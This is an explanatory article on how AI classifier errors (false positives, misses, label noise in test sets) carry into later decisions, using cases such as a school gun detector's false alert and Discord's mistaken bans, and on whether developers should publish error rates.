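# Errors of AI classifiers: how they carry into later decisions, and whether error rates should be reported

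## Kinds of classifier error and how they are counted

A classifier assigns each item it receives to a category, such as harmful or harmless for a message, or gun or no gun for an image. Many classifiers learned their task from examples that people had labelled, and a language model is also a classifier whenever somebody asks it to label or judge. The label usually feeds into a later step, such as removing a post from a platform, adding it to a researcher's total, or training a company's next model. Any mistake in the label carries into that step, and the damage it does there depends on the kind of mistake and how the step uses the label.

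On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting for a ride home after football practice. The school's cameras feed Omnilert, a commercial system that searches video for objects resembling firearms. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal still reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. Tsui and Sottile reported for CNN in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that officers handcuffed Allen, searched him and found a bag of Doritos.

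The classifier made one mistake here, and people caught it within two minutes. The rest of the failure was in how the alert was handled afterwards. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reported that the state's inspector general for education found the alert had gone to fifteen people at once. The inspector general also found that the principal opened it as a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the picture, but did not notice that the alert had been cancelled until after speaking to the police. Omnilert told CNN that the process had "functioned as intended", since the product flags possible threats for humans to check. That describes the design fairly, but someone called the police without waiting for that check.

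### The two-by-two table

An item either belongs to the category of interest or does not, and the classifier either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes, two right and two wrong. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones will miss 10 harmful messages and wrongly flag 495 harmless ones.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
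|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (caught) | 495 (false alarms) | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 (missed) | 9,405 (rightly left alone) | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures are fractions of numbers in this table.

| Measure | Fraction | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate | truly harmful ÷ all | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Accuracy | rightly labelled ÷ all | 9,495 / 10,000 = 94.95% |
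| Recall, or sensitivity | caught ÷ truly harmful | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Miss rate, or false-negative rate | missed ÷ truly harmful | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| False-positive rate | false alarms ÷ truly harmless | 495 / 9,900 = 5% |
| Precision | caught ÷ flagged | 90 / 585 = 15.4% |

Recall and the miss rate always add up to one. One minus the false-positive rate is called specificity, a term common in medicine.

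The same 495 false alarms are 5% of the harmless messages and 85% of the flagged ones. A reader who hears "5% false positives" can easily think that 95% of flags are right, when only 15% are. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on statistical studies that use labels from an AI model, distinguishes the group an misclassified item truly belongs to from the group the classifier puts it in. The false-positive rate and the miss rate divide each error by the size of the true group it comes from, and describe the classifier. Precision divides by the number of items the classifier put in a group, so it also depends on the sizes of the true groups.

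Written out, with *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, the relation that Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, give is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

Precision in the example is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15.4%. With the same classifier, precision rises to 66.7% if 10% of the messages are harmful, and to 94.7% if half are. Accuracy, the figure an advertisement is most likely to give, falls slightly, from 94.95% to 94.5% and then 92.5%, even though a flag has gone from probably wrong to very likely right.

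Accuracy has a worse weakness when the category is rare, because a classifier can score well without catching anything. One that flags nothing labels all 9,900 harmless messages correctly and scores 99%, four percentage points higher than the one that catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages. Recall exposes the problem, since it is 0% for the classifier that flags nothing. Bulgakov and Turchin name precision as the measure that does this, but the precision of a classifier that never flags anything is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

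Real data can come close to this. *Who Is the Regression About?* gives counts from a model that labels job postings as remote or not. In one group of 3,562 postings, only 60 were remote. The model missed 44 of those and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 3,502, so it made 54 mistakes and its accuracy was 98.5%. Flagging nothing would have made 60 mistakes, for an accuracy of 98.3%. In another group of the same size, 1,403 postings were remote. The model missed 743 of those and wrongly flagged 50 of the other 2,159, for an accuracy of 77.7%. Yet recall and precision were both higher in the second group, at 47% against 27% and 93% against 62%. Its precision was higher despite a false-positive rate about eight times that of the first group (2.3% against 0.3%), because it had so many more remote postings to find.

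The Kenwood detector is an extreme example of the same point. The Banner reports that Omnilert has sent staff thousands of alerts since the district bought it in 2023 and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. Thousands of false alarms would be a tiny false-positive rate across all the frames from several thousand cameras over two years, even though they make up nearly all the alerts. The 1% figure is close to precision but not identical to it, since an alert about, say, an officer's holstered pistol would be a correct detection that needs no call. The figure also can't be used to work out recall, which depends on how many guns passed the cameras without an alert.

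### The threshold

Most classifiers compute a score for each item, and somebody chooses the threshold above which the system flags it. Suppose the operator of the message classifier raises the threshold, so that the false-positive rate falls from 5% to 1% and recall falls from 90% to 70%. False alarms drop from 495 to 99, precision rises to 41%, and accuracy rises to 98.7%, but misses triple from 10 to 30. With a high enough threshold, the system flags nothing and is 99% accurate, while with a low enough one it catches every harmful message by flagging all 10,000 messages. For a given set of scores, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

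The number of false alarms added for each miss avoided varies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a constructed example in which 30% of the people in a group are truly positive. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 raises the false-positive rate from 9.3% to 26.9% and reduces the miss rate from 52.6% to 26.6%. Out of 1,000 people, that means 78 fewer misses and about 123 more false alarms. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which can't be determined from the classifier's properties.

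Some operators explain how the consequences of each kind of error shape their priorities. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a service that searches radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites for internal waves, which travel beneath the sea's surface. A false alarm uses up an expert's time, while a missed wave is mostly recoverable because the satellite images the same place again on a 12-day cycle. The operators therefore prioritize precision and require only that recall stay above 80%. They prioritized recall at first, when they had too few examples of waves and wanted as many as they could get. With a gun detector, there may be no second chance to catch a missed gun, so a low threshold with many false alarms can be sensible if the people who receive the alerts can handle them.

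A classifier can also use two thresholds instead of one. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) does this for database queries that language models answer. The system accepts records that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a slower, stronger model. Raising the upper threshold reduces false positives and lowering the lower one reduces misses, but either change sends more records to the stronger model. The paper counts no errors among these records, but only because it defines the stronger model's answers as correct.

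### Where the true labels come from

The same assumption applies to the whole two-by-two table. The columns are labelled "truly harmful" and "truly harmless", and in practice "truly" means that a careful human process reached that verdict. People misread items, apply definitions differently and get tired. Even in the Kenwood case, where a police search settled whether there was a gun, accounts differ on what the system had reacted to. The Banner reports that a spokesperson for Omnilert blamed the lighting and flaws in the picture for the bag's resemblance to a gun. Allen saw the picture from the police and disagreed that the bag resembled a gun, and the inspector general concluded that the system had reacted to the position and angle of his hand, not to the bag. When one reader calls a message a threat and another calls it a joke, no physical search can settle which it is.

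Measuring a classifier's errors well takes a lot of work. OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of software security risks, publishes a top ten for applications that use language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares that ranking with a large collection of incidents that a classifier had sorted. Measuring precision meant checking 323 of the classifier's decisions by hand, and measuring recall required a reviewer to judge another 1,200 incidents. Recall usually takes more work to measure, because someone has to look for misses among the items the classifier did not flag. The procedure includes a blind step to keep the classifier's mistakes from carrying over into the reference labels.

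Even the test sets used to rank models contain wrong labels. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a paper on datasets assembled by an automatic detector, cites work from 2021 documenting pervasive label errors in benchmarks. These errors can keep a perfect classifier from getting a perfect score. They also mean that a published error rate estimates how often a classifier disagrees with the particular people who labelled the test set, and readers ought to know who those people were.

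### What people do with labels

Five uses of a label matter for the question of what to report, and they are sensitive to different errors.

The most visible use of a classifier is to act on a single item. The chat platform Discord matches uploaded images against known harmful material. Between May and early July 2026, its system flagged harmless pictures of grids, including chessboards and inventories from the game *Minecraft*. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that one user was permanently suspended for alleged child sexual abuse material after posting a *Minecraft* screenshot. Discord had intended only to pause uploads while a person reviewed the match, but a bug issued bans instead and kept them from lifting, according to the company's statements in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*. About 8,400 accounts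 lost access. Windows Central calls this a very small number compared with more than 200 million monthly users, and it is only about 0.004% of them. For a person whose account has just been flagged, however, the relevant measure is precision, the share of flagged accounts that were flagged correctly. Calculating it would require knowing how many accounts Discord flagged correctly over the same weeks.

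Errors matter less in one respect when a classifier is used to count a class, because false alarms and misses offset each other in the total, though rarely exactly. The message classifier reports 585 harmful messages when there are 100. In the OWASP study, precision ranged from 93% for one type of incident to 13% for another, so raw counts would have been nearly accurate for some risks and mostly false alarms for others. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (2025) compares LENA and VTC, two programs that label who is speaking in recordings of children's surroundings. Their estimates often do not overlap, partly because the programs balance recall and precision differently. The paper recommends that developers let users adjust that balance.

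Comparisons between groups can be wrong even when a classifier applies the same rule to everyone. The constructed example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has a second group, in which 50% of people are truly positive. At the shared threshold of 0.50, precision is similar in the two groups (73.1% and 68.5%), but the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. By the precision formula above, an imperfect classifier cannot have the same precision, false-positive rate and miss rate in two groups that differ in prevalence. Anyone who interprets a difference in flag rates as a real difference between the groups needs to know how much of it comes from differential error, meaning error rates that differ between the things being compared.

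People also use classifiers' labels to score and train other models. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, builds its reference answers through two chains of automated steps. In one chain, the final step had an error rate of 31.41% when the earlier steps were correct and 47.45% when they were not, although flawed earlier steps accounted for only 15.73% of the final errors. Similarly, when a low-precision detector picks the "positive" examples for a training dataset, many of them are actually negative.

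The last use is guarding a system. A safety filter blocks or reroutes requests to an AI model or answers from it, and a monitor checks the model's conversation or actions and raises an alarm. The items being classified may come from someone trying to evade detection. Because real attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate has to be very low for alarms to be worth investigating.

People hold four views on what a developer should publish about a classifier's errors. The first is to report a single headline score, so that classifiers are easy to compare. The second is to report the false-positive rate and the miss rate beside every such score. The third is to use those error rates to correct the count, comparison or estimate that is based on the labels, and to publish the corrected result with its uncertainty. The fourth is to measure errors in the final decisions, such as how many people were wrongly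 banned or how many attacks got through.

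## The case for one headline score, and what a plateau in it means

A single score always lets you rank fifty classifiers. A pair of error rates often doesn't, because one classifier may raise fewer false alarms while another misses fewer cases, and neither is better until somebody decides how much each kind of error matters. The argument for a single score gets stronger as the number of categories grows. ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which researchers have compared image classifiers for more than a decade, has 1,000 categories, so a full account of a classifier's errors would cover 999,000 kinds of mistake, and almost everyone reports accuracy instead.

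Error rates also depend on a threshold that customers will probably change, so a developer who publishes one pair of rates is describing a setting that many of them won't use.

This argument supports using the AUC, or area under the curve, but not accuracy, which also changes with the threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The AUC doesn't change with the threshold, or with prevalence as long as the positives and negatives themselves stay similar. Its drawback is that it includes thresholds nobody would choose.

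### Whether the order survives a new test set

A ranking is of little use if it depends on which items are in the test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten categories. They took images from the same sources as the originals, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran classifiers from a decade of research on the old and new sets. Researchers had tuned their models against the old images for years, so recent gains might vanish on new ones.

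Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order hardly changed. The top ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and slipped to third place, while AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th. In percentage points, the relation on ImageNet was close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

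A one-point gain on the old test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the gain was 1.7 points. If the newer models had merely fitted the old images, their advantage would have shrunk on the new tests.

The scores were much less dependable than the models' ranking. Recht and colleagues also assembled three ImageNet test sets from one pool of photographs. All three had checked labels, but they differed in how often crowd workers had picked the images as examples of their categories. The models' average accuracy ranged from 2.1 points above the original test to 11.8 points below it. That spread is about as wide as the one among all the convolutional networks they tested that came after AlexNet. A buyer can infer that a model scoring 80% is probably better than one that scores 75%, but not how often it will be wrong on their own photographs.

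The paper includes a simple model of how this could happen, which its authors do not claim is the true explanation. Each classifier has a single number *s* for its skill, and each image has a number for its difficulty. The difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, accuracy on the whole test is:

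$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

A harder test has a larger μ and lowers every score, but the classifier with the larger *s* stays ahead. The case for a headline score depends on the ranking staying roughly the same across tests in this way. If classifiers are good at different things, a single *s* for each can't describe them, and their ranking can change with the mix of items.

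Rankings were also mostly stable in newer tests. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for library-style classification, ranked 24 models on assigning subjects to texts. The rank correlation between two natural collections was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, but agreement with the benchmark's synthetic collection was lower. *YourBench* (2025) used software to write new versions of seven subject exams from MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. Eight models kept the same order on their average scores. Subject by subject, the rank correlation between old and new scores was only about 0.30, perhaps partly because some subjects became harder than others.

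Comparing two test sets may understate how good each one is, because both are samples subject to random variation. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on tables, shows that a benchmark's ranking is on average closer to the ranking over all possible datasets than to a second benchmark's ranking. But this result requires the two benchmarks to be independent samples, and the ImageNet replica shares its category scheme with the original.

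Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the original ImageNet test images, then looked for errors in test sets derived from ImageNet by checking images on which two strong, dissimilar models agreed. The models' shared answer contradicted the corrected ImageNet label 4.7% of the time and the label in Recht's replica 11.2% of the time. A classifier that had learned ImageNet's mistakes could therefore keep its rank on both tests.

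Rankings are also less reliable when scores are close. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) repeatedly drew a random half of its 899 test items, and the leading model stayed first in 94% of the draws, but the test could not distinguish gaps of less than about two points from chance. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) found that certain items favour certain families of language models, and that this pattern reappeared in a separate half of the data on every benchmark. A different mix of items could therefore reorder nearly tied models, although on one benchmark, WinoGrande, the pattern caused no extra reversals.

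### What wrong labels do to the score

A headline score sometimes stops rising even though models or training data are still improving. Errors in the test labels are one possible reason for such a plateau.

Take a classifier with two categories and a true accuracy of *a*. Suppose a share *e* of the test labels are wrong, at the same rate in both categories and independently of the classifier's own mistakes. The classifier gets credit when it is right and the label is right, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*). It also gets credit when both are wrong, because the two mistakes match, and that has probability (1 − *a*)*e*. So:

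$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With 5% of labels wrong, the results are:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | True errors per 1,000 items | Apparent errors per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 50 | 95 |
| 98% | 93.2% | 20 | 68 |
| 99% | 94.1% | 10 | 59 |
| 100% | 95.0% | 0 | 50 |

Raising a classifier's accuracy from 98% to 99% halves its real errors, but its score rises by only 0.9 points and its apparent errors fall by only 13%. Noise at this level reduces each point gained by just a tenth, so it wouldn't flatten the score of a classifier that still had much room to improve. But when a classifier is nearly perfect, few real errors are left to remove, and they are mixed in with 50 apparent errors per 1,000 that no improvement can fix. On a test of 899 items, a gain of 0.9 points could easily be chance.

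With many categories, the second term is close to zero because a wrong answer has to match one particular wrong label, so measured accuracy is about *a*(1 − *e*).

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Many classifiers learn from labels produced by the same process as the test labels, so they can learn the same mistakes. In ImageNet, for example, seven trained annotators working with Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the 50,000 test labels to be wrong. A third of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Rescoring on the new labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that accepts images, from 72.5% to 77.6%, but raised the score of EVA-02, a supervised image classifier, only from 91.33% to 91.38%.

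EVA-02's score barely changed because the model had been marked correct when it repeated mistakes in the original labels. Among images with at least one valid label, 4,150 had a wrong original label, and the published figures imply that EVA-02 gave the same wrong label for at least about a third of them. Categories that look alike would explain some of these matches, but independent mistakes among 1,000 categories should rarely match this often.

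Not all of GPT-5.4's gains come from fixing wrong labels. The new scoring is more lenient, because when an image has several valid labels, a prediction that matches any of them counts as correct. The annotators also saw suggestions from models, which may have influenced them.

The effect on the ranking by headline score was modest and confined to models that were nearly tied. Of the ten models tested, the top two and the bottom three kept their places. The five in between, which had started within 2.2 points of one another, all changed places.

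### Telling the causes of a plateau apart

A score can plateau because some labels are wrong, because some items are ambiguous and have no single right answer, or because the classifiers have reached a real limit. To tell these causes apart, careful people can relabel the test items and rescore the classifiers' old predictions against the new labels. If the score jumps, wrong labels were lowering it. If experts working independently can't agree on an item, the item is ambiguous. Errors that remain on relabeled items where the experts do agree are the classifier's mistakes.

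Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did much of this for ten well-known test sets. An algorithm used a trained model's predictions to flag labels that looked wrong, and five crowd workers judged each flagged label that was checked. On average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of quick sketches. In ImageNet, 2,916 labels failed this check, but the workers agreed on a replacement for only 1,428. About 40% of the apparent mistakes were ambiguous to the workers, who thought both the old label and the proposed one fitted 597 images and reached no majority on another 598.

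The error rate also depends on who checks and what they count as wrong. Experts who spent about a minute on each image, compared with five seconds for crowd workers, found problems in 16% of the ImageNet images that the algorithm had not flagged, which put the total closer to 20% than to the original 6%. In more than half of these additional cases, a second label also fitted the image. Volkov and colleagues do not count such cases as errors, so their 12% does not simply contradict the higher total.

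Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, which is good evidence for the headline score. But on the 1,428 correctable images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. The way the images were selected probably contributed too, since a ResNet-50 model had helped flag them and ResNet-50 came second. Still, the result means that a small, stable-looking share of wrong labels can favour one kind of model, and that a noisier test could rank the wrong model first.

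A current example is word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether *bank* means a riverside or an institution. The best published systems scored between about 79% and 83% for years. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) started from a version of the test that other researchers had corrected in 2022. Three lexicographers independently reviewed 363 of its 4,917 items without knowing the existing labels. Where at least two chose the same meaning, it became the label. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. Philippov and colleagues then scored each system's unchanged predictions against the original labels, the 2022 labels and the new ones.

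| System | Original labels | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, a general language model | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| SANDWiCH, a specialised system | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| ConSeC, an older specialised system | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |

SANDWiCH scored 1.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the original labels, but it scores 10.4 points lower on the latest ones. Anyone comparing the headline scores on the original labels would have concluded that the two systems were about equally good.

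Philippov and colleagues argue that labels now limit progress on this task. Their argument is convincing for the language models, but the older specialised systems gained only three or four points from the label corrections and remain far behind GPT-5.5. The older systems' plateau was mostly a real limit, though bad training labels contributed to it. When the researchers relabelled the training data and retrained three of these systems without changing their design, the scores rose by several points.

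The selection of items favours GPT-5.5. Reviewers saw an item only if at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with its label, so the review could overturn only labels that GPT-5.5 already disagreed with. But this can't explain most of the gain, since 6.4 of the 10.2 points came from the 2022 correction, before GPT-5.5 existed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released after the selection, also gained 3.3 points from the final step, close to GPT-5.5's 3.8.

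Some of the remaining error comes from ambiguity. The test's dictionary has separate entries for *week* as any seven days and as seven days beginning on a Sunday. On the hard items, the lexicographers' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When the researchers merged closely related meanings, GPT-5.5's score rose from 95.6% to 98.7%. Merging categories makes any test easier, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the finer distinctions were meaningless, but the lexicographers' disagreement makes that more plausible.

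Relabelling can leave mistakes in place or add new ones, according to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025). Volkov and colleagues describe earlier work in which trained annotators re-examined difficult images where GPT-4o's answers had differed from theirs, and accepted the model's answer about half the time. Relabelling a random sample as well as the suspicious items helps, because a review limited to items where one model's answer differs from the label can't find the mistakes that the model and the labels share.

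### What a flat score can hide

Even with perfect labels, accuracy can plateau while the mix of errors changes. Suppose a new version of the message classifier misses 60 harmful messages instead of 10 and raises 445 false alarms instead of 495. Both versions make 505 mistakes, so accuracy stays at 94.95%, but recall falls from 90% to 40%.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar exchange in real data. It studies test sets made of images that earlier models got wrong, which tend to include many bad labels. Accepting additional valid answers raised the accuracy of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. In a comparison that also withdrew credit for naming things absent from the picture, the model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be chance. Yet the corrections turned 26% of its errors into correct answers and 13% of its correct answers into errors.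 As with ImageNet, the corrections changed the models' rankings less than their accuracy.

A higher score can also go with a worse final result. *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels* (Autenrieth, Karchev and colleagues, 2026) considers scientists who want to estimate something from a mixture of different kinds of object when they aren't sure what kind each one is. A classifier gives each object a probability of belonging to each kind. The scientists draw labels at random from those probabilities, compute their estimate, repeat this many times and average the results.

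The aim of a simulation with 5,000 objects of three kinds was to estimate the mean of a measurement. One classifier used only side information about each object, and another used only the measurement. The classifier with side information had higher accuracy (66.4% against 55.0%) and higher AUC (0.838 against 0.732, averaged over the three kinds), but it led to an inaccurate estimate of the mean. The classifier that used the measurement led to the same estimate as the true labels would have.

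The explanation is a condition on how the errors relate to the measurement. Write *Y* for the measurement, *X* for the side information, *L* for the true kind and *q<sub>k</sub>* for the probability the classifier gives to kind *k*. The condition is:

$$\mathbb{E}[q_k(X,Y) \mid Y] = P(L=k \mid Y)$$

Among objects with the same measurement, the classifier's probabilities must average to the true share of each kind. If 30% of such objects are of kind *k*, the classifier can give half of them a 10% probability of being *k* and the other half 50% without shifting the final estimate. The classifier that used only side information did not meet this condition because it ignored the measurement, so its errors varied systematically with the quantity the scientists wanted to average.

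Autenrieth and colleagues also added random errors to the probabilities from a classifier that used both sources of information. The AUC fell, but the final estimates stayed very similar, because the added errors averaged out at each value of the measurement.

A better classifier still helped in a second simulation, which mixed about 5,000 supernovae of the type astronomers use to measure cosmic distances with other exploding stars, which made up a third of the sample. A classifier with extra information and one without it both recovered the cosmology built into the simulation, but the one without it gave a result about 20% less precise. Both studies used simulated data, where the truth is known. With real data, scientists would need a representative set of objects with true labels. They could then group objects with similar measurements and compare the average probability the classifier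 gives a type in each group with that type's true share, which neither accuracy nor AUC does.

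## The case for publishing error rates beside every score

The basic argument for publishing a classifier's false-positive rate and miss rate is that readers can't work them out from its accuracy, even if they also know the prevalence. The message classifier's accuracy would be 94.95% if it caught no harmful messages and wrongly flagged 4.1% of harmless ones, or if it caught every harmful message and wrongly flagged 5.1% of harmless ones. Readers who have both rates can calculate accuracy at any prevalence.

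Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) argued against using accuracy to compare classifiers in *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*. They compared standard learning algorithms on benchmark datasets, and the results made them doubt the conclusions of studies that had relied on accuracy. Comparing classifiers by accuracy assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and that the mix of items will be the same in use as in the test set. Often neither assumption is true. They recommended ROC analysis instead, which uses the whole curve that the AUC summarises.

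Publishing the curve also meets the objection that a pair of error rates describes only one threshold, which many customers will change. A developer can publish the rates at several thresholds and say which is the default. Raising the message classifier's threshold, as in the first section, avoids 396 false alarms per 10,000 messages and adds 20 misses, so it makes sense for anyone who thinks a miss is less than about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. A platform for children and a marketplace for used furniture could reasonably choose different thresholds, even though the higher one gives better accuracy for both.

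The same arithmetic lets a buyer rank fifty classifiers by expected harm. The ranking will differ between buyers, but so do their needs.

### Why false alarms matter most when the target is rare

The precision formula from the first section follows from counting. Take *N* items, of which a share *p* are truly positive. A classifier with recall *r* correctly flags *rpN* of them, and with a false-positive rate of *f* it wrongly flags *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of the rest. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels. Dividing the correct flags by the false alarms instead gives a version that is easier to reason with:

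$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

The first factor depends on where somebody uses the classifier, and the second depends on the classifier and its threshold. A customer can therefore combine a developer's published error rates with the prevalence in their own setting, provided those rates still apply there. They can't do this with a published precision figure alone, because precision depends on the prevalence in the test set.

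Most flags are right only if the product is greater than one. When *p* is small, this means *f* must be below roughly *p* × *r*. If the target is present in one item in 50,000, the classifier needs a false-positive rate below about one in 50,000, even with perfect recall. Better recall can't make up for a high false-positive rate, because recall can't exceed 100%. Raising it from 70% to 100% improves the ratio by only about 43%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth improves it tenfold.

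In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He expanded the argument a year later in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a million log records a day, and one security officer, who probably has other duties. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records come from an intrusion, a prevalence of 0.002%. To count daily false alarms, he grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each.

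| Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | about 2% |

At this site, a detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless event in a thousand would produce 100 false alarms and two real ones every day. Axelsson expected that with so many false alarms, nobody would care when the alarm went off. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

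Axelsson then compared published results for real detectors with a target of 70% recall at one false alarm per 100,000 events. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close, including the best performer in the largest test. But he suspected that this test made false alarms too easy to avoid, because the harmless traffic hardly changed between the training and test data.

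The assumed number of intrusions is a guess, as Axelsson acknowledged, but the conclusion holds even if the guess is far too low. With ten times as many intrusions, a detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would still be wrong in five of every six alarms. A false-positive rate also needs a stated unit, such as a log record, a video frame or a whole conversation, because the choice of unit can matter just as much as the number of intrusions. If each false alarm came from a single record, 100 false alarms a day would be 1 in 1,000 events but only 1 in 10,000 records, and a vendor could truthfully quote either rate.

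Axelsson also calculated the chance that there is no intrusion when there is no alarm. It is close to 100% for any plausible detector, so he saw no cause for concern. But intrusions are so rare that it would be 99.998% even for a detector that was switched off. Only recall shows whether the detector misses the two daily intrusions, so a very low false-positive rate is necessary in Axelsson's case but not sufficient.

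### Counting actions and judging them

Companies often publish many numbers about their classifiers but no error rates. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, a critique of the EU's reporting rules for online platforms, Davy distinguishes operational metrics from evaluation metrics. Operational metrics count what a system did, such as how many posts it removed and how many users appealed. Evaluation metrics, such as precision, recall and prevalence, also require a person to judge which posts broke the rules.

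Davy's example is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In late 2024, its actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. That suggests more wrongful removals, but it doesn't show how many, because some people never appeal and willingness to appeal varies between groups.

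Experts had raised this with the company, then called Facebook, in 2019. Facebook had set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group to assess its public reports on rule enforcement. Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale chaired the group, and its members were paid, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2019). Plumb (2019) summarised the findings for Facebook in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*. The group considered the existing measures reasonable but made 15 recommendations, the first being to release accuracy rates. According to Davy, the group wanted precision, recall and similar measures for both human and automated decisions. It also wanted Facebook to publish how often appeals succeed, but not as the only public measure of accuracy.

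Facebook responded in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) that reasonable people disagree about whether some posts break the rules, which makes it hard to define a correct decision and therefore a false positive or a miss. The relabelling of ImageNet showed that this difficulty is real. But Facebook was already publishing prevalence, its estimate of how often people view posts that break the rules, and its reviewers had to decide which sampled posts broke them to produce that estimate. Ambiguous posts didn't prevent Facebook from publishing prevalence, so they are a weak reason for withholding error rates. Facebook could also have calculated each rate twice, counting the ambiguous posts first as violations and then as harmless, and published the range.

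The Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's moderation decisions, noted that the company had separate internal error rates for human moderators and automation but refused to share them, saying the Board didn't reasonably need them for its decision.

Facebook had a better argument for not reporting recall. The advisory group asked it to report the posts it acted on as a proportion of all violating posts, which is close to recall as long as most of those actions are right. Facebook would have needed to estimate the total number of violating posts, but it sampled views, and a small share of posts gets most of the views. Posts it removed before anybody saw them could also be missing from the sample. Facebook concluded that a reliable count would take a separate labelling effort, and it gave other measures priority. The extra work is a fair objection, but without this figure the public has no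 measure of what the system misses.

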